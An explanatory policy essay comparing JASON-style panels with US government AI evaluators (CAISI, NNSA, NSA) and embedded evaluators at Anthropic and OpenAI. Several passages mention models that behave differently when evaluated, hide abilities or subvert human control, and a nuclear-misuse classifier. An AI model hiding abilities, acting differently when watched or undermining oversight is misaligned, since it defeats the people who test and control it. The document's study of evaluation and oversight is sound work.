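| Who picks the questions? | Jasons and sponsors together, or Congress | Mostly the agency | Mostly the sponsoring agency | Sponsors and the Academies together, or Congress |
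| Who controls the findings? | Jasons write them; the sponsor owns the report | The board writes them; the public can often obtain them | Staff write them; the sponsor usually controls release | The Academies write and publish them, except for protected material |
| Who can stop the money? | The office holding the main contract, or a sponsor for its own study | The agency | The sponsoring agency, which reviews the center at least every five years | The sponsor of each study |

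The Academies have the most control over their findings. Congress often chooses their subjects. Section 283 of the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* gave the Pentagon 60 days to seek an Academies study of how China and the United States recruit defense researchers. A sponsor can still cut off a study it no longer wants. In August 2017 the Interior Department told the Academies to stop work on a study of the health effects of surface coal mining, and they never finished the report.

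FFRDCs have steadier funding than the others and enough staff to spend years on a problem, but they also depend more on the agency that pays for them. An FFRDC can tell its sponsor bad news, as the Institute for Defense Analyses did about the hafnium bomb, but its analysts have no university salary to fall back on.

The client can cut off funding for every adviser in the table, so JASON's experience in 2019 was unusual only in its details. JASON has an advantage over an appointed board because its members can stay together while they look for another client.

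### Cost, duplication and control

The government's first argument for cutting committees is cost. Trump's executive order of February 2025 aimed to reduce "waste and abuse," and Nature found that the administration had since ended more than 100 expert panels. By August 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists had counted 150 committees terminated at science agencies in 2025 alone, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

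Closing boards probably saves little money. Members of the Pentagon boards are unpaid, Latin Times pointed out, and the Pentagon described its new $1.4 million council as cheap. Committees also take up officials' time, which Robert Gates complained about when he cut boards as defense secretary. That time is harder to measure than travel expenses, but saving it is a better reason to close a board.

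Duplication is a stronger argument for ending committees. White House spokesman Kush Desai complained of a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" that had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to manage advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, agreed that some committees become obsolete and that agencies should regularly check whether each is worth its cost. But such a review should produce reasons specific to each committee. Michigan Public reported that the White House did not respond when reporters asked why it had ended particular ones. The Navy's 2019 notice gave no explanation either.

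The administration also has a democratic argument, which is that voters elect a president, who appoints secretaries to carry out a program, but nobody elects the scientists who advise them. In April 2026 the White House fired all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision about officials who exercise government power without Senate confirmation.

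This argument has some force for a board that helps govern an agency, but much less for a committee that can only advise, because an elected government can reject the advice. A new secretary may reasonably want some advisers who share the administration's goals, and Austin and Hegseth both acted on that view. But a secretary who appoints only people who agree with him learns little from them. Congress anticipated this problem when it required committees to be balanced, and courts can enforce that requirement. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the health secretary's choices for a vaccine panel because they probably violated that requirement.

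Democratic control also depends on the public knowing who gives the advice. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, valued the committees because they let experts "openly adjudicate" the issues of the day. JASON does not publish its roster, so it does worse on this point than the boards that Hegseth emptied.

Some dismissed advisers have carried on without the government. After the Commerce Department closed the Census Bureau's scientific committee in March 2025, its members formed an independent version and published their recommendations. Scientists who advised on weapons cannot easily do the same, because without clearances and a sponsor they lose access to the secret data that made their advice useful. They are also not allowed to publish the secret information they already know.

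## How independent are the government's own AI safety evaluators?

The US government relies mainly on staff inside its own agencies to judge whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid or design a weapon. They work mostly at a small testing center in the Commerce Department, the NNSA and its weapons laboratories, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks.

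None of these bodies chooses its own members as JASON does, and senior officials can keep the evaluators' findings from the public. In 2026 the White House removed the Commerce center's new director after four days, and officials later reportedly told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

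In late 2023 the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's main job was to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It had no power to make developers provide their models, so in 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published the results of tests they had run on a model from each company before release. The US institute also formed a task force called TRAINS, with specialists from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and several other agencies, to study the national security risks of AI.

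In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. At an awards ceremony in May, Lutnick had said he wanted companies to have somewhere to take a model for checking, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In the fall of 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," though CAISI is still the more familiar name.

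The center has two jobs that can conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests of whether models pose national security risks, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It works on these tests with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and helps "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards." An official with both duties might hesitate to announce that a leading American model is dangerous, because foreign regulators would be quick to quote the finding.

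Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. A bill before the House would do so. A commerce secretary created the center in its present form, and a later one could reorganize or close it. JASON now has more legal protection than CAISI, because Congress requires the Pentagon to keep a contract for it.

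CAISI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both accounts imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI does have some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

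In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that it had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). These agreements give CAISI access to models before their public release. But they are voluntary, and Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

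### Testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge

The NNSA has the strongest claim to be the right evaluator in its field because much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret by law. Most of a model's developers would be unable to recognize a correct answer about weapon design if the model gave one.

In April 2024 the NNSA began working with Anthropic to test whether the company's Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a top-secret system for government specialists to question. The NNSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and Anthropic then developed a classifier, a separate AI model that reads conversations with Claude and flags any that look like attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic described the work in August 2025 in *Developing Nuclear Safeguards for AI Through Public-Private Partnership*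 and an accompanying technical post.

The NNSA could not share weapons secrets with Anthropic, which did not want to hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's engineers. The list was meant to distinguish, for example, a student's question about reactors from a question about building a bomb. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts.

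In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent. If all three figures are right, roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, and perhaps 80 were harmless. A perfect score on 80 prompts cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 3 or 4 percent. Almost all prompts in real use are harmless, so that rate would produce a great many false alarms across millions of conversations. When Anthropic began using the classifier, it did find some false alarms in conversations about events in the Middle East, and said that a second stage of review helped to sort them out.

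Anthropic published the general method behind its filter and the filter's accuracy on a small test, and it planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry group. Neither the company nor the NNSA published the list of warning signs or what the specialists had learned about Claude's own nuclear knowledge, so the public did not learn how much danger the filter had to guard against.

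There are good reasons to keep both of those things secret, since a list of warning signs would help people avoid them. But secrecy also makes it hard to answer critics such as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes AI companies. She argued in Wired in October 2025 that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would be little evidence of how thorough the NNSA's questions were. The NNSA may have a good reply, but outsiders can't check it.

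The NNSA has less reason to play down this danger than it had to withhold JASON's findings on plutonium, because it does not sell AI models and has a strong interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But Transformer notes that its parent, the Energy Department, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which gives the department some reason to stay on good terms with them.

### The June order and the secret framework

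On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a central role in judging frontier models. The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. The framework allows the government to have a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

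The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, Fortune (2026) reported. The director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter published by Senator Ted Budd's office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). This gives one official much of the control over both the questions and the findings. The NSA is an unusual choice of neutral judge because it breaks into foreign computers and could find a model that is good at hacking very useful. But it probably knows more about advanced hacking than any other part of the government.

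As the law firm Pillsbury noted, Trump stated in the order that he was not creating a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the arrangement "voluntary in form" but described the classified tests and the review period as substantial new procedures.

Officials finished the framework around August 1. An official would not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The next day White House staff went over the framework with companies, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. But the public and much of the industry still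 did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to them. In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group says officials set up the review process without "legal authority of any kind." That charge is too strong against a voluntary program, because the government does not need a law to ask a company for something. The charge is more convincing if companies cannot safely refuse.

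The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that the office had to provide:

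| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and other privileges |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberation and other privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

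Officials began clearing particular customers to use a model before its release in late June, five weeks before they finished the framework. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft written nine days before Trump signed the June order. It also withheld that draft.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the exact tests were public, a hostile government could learn what American officials worry about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But it is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret. Publishing the rules on how long a review may last, or whether a company can appeal, would not help anyone hack a computer. By early November no court had ruled on the government's reasons.

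### The withdrawal of two models

On June 12, while the framework was still being written, the Commerce Department used legally binding export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and it did not allow them back until July 1, according to Lawfare. Semafor described the measure as blocking foreign nationals from using the models. This may have taken the models offline entirely because a company with customers around the world cannot easily check everyone's nationality.

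The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved users, and OpenAI initially did so. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair for June, when developers deciding whether to cooperate had just seen from Anthropic's case what the Commerce Department could do.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it might have been expected to inform this decision. It apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before the withdrawal, and officials reportedly briefed its director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. This account relies partly on unnamed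 sources, and a technical briefing can matter more than anyone admits afterward. Still, CAISI's experts were much closer to the decision than the Jasons usually get, and there is little sign that this gave them more influence.

### Documented and feared pressure

The best-documented interference with CAISI concerns who runs it. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. By contrast, DARPA failed to add three members to JASON in 2002, even though it held the group's contract.

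Officials have also restricted what CAISI publishes. In May, the Commerce Department took a description of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took the report seriously and wrote to the White House, asking officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible."

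CAISI published some work during the pause, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. On July 17, NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST later listed an entry on the next version, GLM-5.3. On November 24, the center asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift," the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task.

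CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 suggests that the center can still publish findings its superiors may dislike. CAISI judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model only about four months older. It also found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to trick into misbehaving than other downloadable Chinese models (NIST, 2026), a finding that an agency seeking only to discredit Chinese AI would have left out.

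CAISI's candor about a Chinese company does not show how it would treat an American one. According to the Associated Press, critics mainly fear that officials will see findings "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry." If the accounts of the June pause are right, at least some reports have already been muted. Nobody has produced an altered draft, and no named employee has said that an official changed a result. The pause also makes alteration harder to detect, because outsiders have fewer reports to compare with the companies' own tests.

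Officials have since moved CAISI's leaders closer to the president. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report to the White House informally.

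Better coordination is a sensible aim, given how little CAISI's tests seem to have mattered in June. Some people told the Associated Press that the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. But Cairncross's office refused to release the framework. If he helps manage CAISI, he will have a say over both the people who test the models and what the public learns about the rules for testing them.

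### A supplier that set conditions

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a separate matter, but it shows what a security agency may do to a company that refuses its demands. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to run on highly restricted classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful use cases." Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that attack without human intervention.

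In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security," a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. In practice it bars defense contractors from doing business with the company, according to Vincent (2026), writing for the news site DefenseScoop. The Pentagon acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

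In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

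The government has a real concern, because a commander would not want to depend on a system that its maker could restrict during an operation. But any company that updates its own models has a similar ability, so this concern does not explain why the Pentagon singled out the company that had refused its terms. The San Francisco judge looked at the Pentagon's motive, while the appeals court's majority gave more weight to what Anthropic could do. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can be both a genuine risk and a target of retaliation.

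In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that the Pentagon's stated reason "was pretextual," because officials there had announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would apply nationwide, because Congress gave the court exclusive authority over such designations. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

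The Anthropic case is imperfect evidence about advisers, because a supplier has a different kind of power over the government. Anthropic could withhold something the military wanted to use, while an adviser can only give officials findings they may not want to hear and are free to ignore. The Jasons, for example, could not stop the Pentagon from using their sensors however it liked. The Pentagon therefore has a much better reason to object to a supplier's conditions than to an adviser's findings. Anthropic also had commercial interests in the outcome, which is one reason to be careful about treating it as a neutral expert.

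Even so, the dispute matters for evaluators because they depend on the same companies for access to models. The NNSA could test Claude on a secret system only because Anthropic agreed to put it there. A company that has seen the Pentagon punish a competitor may be more willing to hand over its models but less willing to volunteer bad news about them. If hostility toward Anthropic contributed to Burns's removal, the administration's relations with one supplier have already affected the choice of an evaluator.

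### The case for and against working inside

The three bodies compare as follows on the four questions that matter for JASON:

| | CAISI | NNSA and its laboratories | NSA and the June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members? | The Commerce Department, though the White House has intervened | The NNSA and the contractors that run the laboratories | The agencies hire their own staff |
| Who picks the questions? | The Commerce Department and White House, within agreements with companies | The NNSA, together with the company in the Anthropic case | The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency |
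| Who controls the findings? | The Commerce Department and White House | The NNSA controls secret findings, and a company can publish its own | The NSA director decides when to share assessments |
| Who can stop the money? | Congress or the Commerce Department | Congress or the Energy Department | Congress or the agencies |

The case for putting experts inside these agencies is strongest when the evaluations need secret data. Only people with clearances can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right, and the NSA can compare a model's hacking with methods that outsiders would not know about. JASON's members are outsiders with clearances, but a few weeks of work each summer would not be enough to test every new model. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon all came out within a short period this fall, and an evaluator with 30 days for each needs staff and equipment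 ready.

Working inside government can also give experts authority, because an agency can order a company to do something and an outside adviser cannot. But experts gain that authority only if the officials who hold it are prepared to listen to them. CAISI has no power to give such orders, and the Commerce Department seems to have made little use of its tests when it acted against Anthropic.

Companies may also be more willing to show unreleased models to an agency that can protect their secrets. But CAISI appears to have achieved less with this access than the British institute has. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but a shortage of money and staff is a more likely explanation.

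The first argument against the evaluators' independence is that their agencies have other missions. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department for this reason, but each has its own interests. The War Department, for instance, wants to use the models, and its quarrel with Anthropic began when the company limited how the department could use them.

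Secrecy is the second problem, and it would get worse if more of the work moved to the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." Budd made the more practical point in his letter that researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings when they can read them. Under the June order, the NSA could find a serious weakness in a model, and the independent researchers best placed to study it might never hear of it.

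The last problem is that officials can dismiss or reassign the people who do the work. CAISI's technical staff lack the Jasons' university tenure, but they could probably earn far more at AI companies than they do in government. That protects them from the White House by making it easier to resign in protest, but it also makes them somewhat less independent of the industry, because their likely employers are the companies whose models they test.

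Britain's institute is also part of a government and has no regulatory powers, yet it has more money than CAISI and appears to have more influence. Some of CAISI's weakness therefore comes from its small budget and lack of legal protection, and Congress could fix both without moving it. But a law securing the center's existence would not give it control over its reports. The NNSA withheld JASON's plutonium findings even though Congress had ordered the study.

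## Could a panel like JASON give independent advice on AI safety?

A panel of outside scientists with security clearances could probably judge whether the evidence for an AI system's safety is any good. It would be much worse at testing each new model, because models improve too quickly for a summer study to keep up and the companies that own them can refuse access. JASON has studied a related subject once, with mixed results.

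### JASON's 2017 study

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON four yes-or-no questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any task a person can. Two were about whether researchers had made the breakthroughs AGI would need. Another was whether scientists understood human social thinking well enough to design machines that users would trust. The last was whether anyone could verify that AI systems would "do what we want them to do." This last question came from a January 2015 open letter on the pitfalls of AI, whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

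Seventeen people briefed the Jasons that June and July. Nine worked at universities, seven for the government, and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, for a company. None of the briefings was secret. The Pentagon cleared the resulting report for public release, and FAS (2017) publicized it when it came out in January.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explained why deep learning was hard to trust. A deep neural network learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. Nobody can read those numbers and see how the network reaches an answer, so its response to every possible input is "unknowable." In one example from the report, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like noise, the network classified the picture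 as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, although it still looked like a panda to a person.

The Jasons thought such mistakes were probably intolerable in military systems. They considered the technology immature in what engineers call the "ilities," such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. They also suspected that the problem might be permanent, because it came from the nature of the networks rather than from careless programming. As a partial remedy, they suggested building a network into a larger system whose other parts would supervise it.

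The JASON scientists were more dismissive of AGI. They saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI and expected deep learning to affect it "only modestly." They wrote that most computer scientists considered warnings of an existential threat "at best uninformed." They advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest.

JASON's judgment about reliability has held up well. Almost ten years later, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) called the science of how people might lose control of AI "to put it generously, nascent" and wrote that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. JASON was also right that only large organizations with huge data sets and many processors could do the most advanced research.

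JASON's forecast about AGI was wrong. Deep learning produced general-purpose models that write software, do mathematics and carry out research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. JASON had partly allowed for this, saying that no machine could yet discuss whether a passerby in a photograph was about to tip a street musician, but that a large enough data set might change that.

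JASON's independence from the Pentagon did not protect it from a mistake that most of the field was making. The research office had written in its request that the country "must develop the science base" for AGI, and JASON told it not to spend much on the subject. But JASON relied on a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause to consider AI an imminent threat. The spending advice has held up better than the forecast, because the breakthrough came from deep learning, while the small field then called AGI research mostly pursued other methods.

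### The argument from JASON

The case for modeling an AI panel on JASON rests on four premises:

1. The government needs technical judgments about AI that companies and its own agencies have reasons to shade.
2. Good judgments require secret information, which cleared outsiders can see.
3. Experts whose livelihoods don't depend on the client can afford to give it bad news.
4. A small group working part-time can answer well-defined questions, largely from evidence that other people have gathered.

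If all four are true, a self-selected group of cleared outsiders should improve the government's decisions about AI.

There is good evidence that companies shade their judgments, at least a little. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it added that exceeding two "seems plausible." METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean a smaller speedup. The government's own testers at CAISI have a separate problem, which is that their superiors can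 keep findings from the public.

Access to secrets is harder to arrange for AI than it was for warheads. The government owned the weapons data that the Jasons needed, so a clearance and an agency's permission were enough. The most important AI secrets, such as training methods and unreleased models, belong to companies, and a clearance doesn't give anyone the right to see them. A study of whether a model could help attack a power grid might need permission from both an intelligence agency and the developer, and each could then remove passages from the report.

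JASON relied on tenure to protect its members' livelihoods, an approach that also fits AI poorly. A tenured physicist could know as much about plutonium as most people at Los Alamos, but many of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies that build them. They often own company stock, which can be worth far more than a panel's fees. Admitting only tenured professors would exclude much of the relevant expertise, as DARPA complained about JASON in 2002, while admitting company employees would give up the protection of tenure.

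Former employees who have sold their stock are a reasonable compromise, though they may still have friends at the company or want to return. METR disclosed that one member of a team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Jasons also have outside ties, but a university rarely has as much at stake in a weapons study as an AI company has in a safety evaluation.

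The premise about part-time work has some support from JASON's history. JASON's 2006 plutonium study relied on the weapons laboratories' measurements. A serious review of an AI company does not need an enormous staff either. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If 40 Jasons spend six weeks on 12 to 15 studies, each study gets 16 to 20 person-weeks.

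But the laboratories gave JASON an agreed physical theory to check, including a formula for the lifetime of a plutonium pit. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how close a model is to escaping human control. Plutonium also behaves the same whether or not anyone is examining it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior. Evaluators therefore have to run many tests on many versions of a model, including versions still in training, which takes a lot of computing power. Even METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, used free computing from the company for the assessment.

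### How quickly the answer goes out of date

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and they count a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. If the trend holds, the length grows over a period of *t* months by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

That factor is about 3.2 between April, when JASON agrees on a question, and October, when officials read its report. If the best models could do ten-hour tasks in April, they could do 32-hour tasks by October. JASON's latest plutonium study took longer. If the group agreed on that study's question in April 2025, the factor would have been about eight by the time it finished the summary and about 22 by the time the NNSA released it.

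These figures overstate how fast a panel's advice would go stale, because they come largely from software tasks whose answers evaluators can check. Models do worse at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

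Advice about methods lasts longer than advice about particular models. JASON's explanation of why neural networks fail is still useful, while a list of what the best network could do in 2016 would now be out of date. A panel could therefore ask whether a test would detect a model that was hiding its abilities, or what evidence would justify releasing a model that can run a laboratory. It should leave the testing of each new model to evaluators who work all year. If its members already had clearances and access, the panel could still answer an urgent question quickly; JASON reviewed the hafnium bomb in a day.

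### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already work year-round with AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. It said evaluators should not own stock in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

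EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but the company can require them to remove sensitive information. METR may disclose any such removal and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information, whereas JASON has no comparable published right.

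METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review (METR 2026) finding that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version. In November METR reviewed the August report that had put the speedup below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

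The same day, METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR concluded that the rate was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

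Keeping information from competitors is a legitimate reason to redact a report, and it is difficult to argue with because that information is often what explains the finding. Redactions were a much smaller problem in March, when Anthropic made five in a report on the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage. METR (2026) judged that publishing those passages would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk.

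Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding. But a company that can remove topics from an assessment can prevent unfavorable findings without redacting anything. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in the future if it criticized redactions.

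Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. He pointed out that METR had disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research center it shared with people from those companies. He added that METR was too small, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. The last objection is the strongest, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot expel a government examiner who annoys it. The social ties are also a fair concern, though the disagreements METR has published since then are evidence that the ties have not silenced it.

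OpenAI has given evaluators less. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would send six people for four months. A team from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

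Each organization works within an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of partners but also said the agreements fell short.

Within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope. Apollo had planned to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether tests could reveal this, whether it happened when OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called his claim a mischaracterization.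 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes outside researchers who thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the text of the agreement. They know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on a right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
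|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members? | METR picks its staff, and Anthropic decides which organizations to admit | Each organization picks its staff, and OpenAI decides which organizations to admit |
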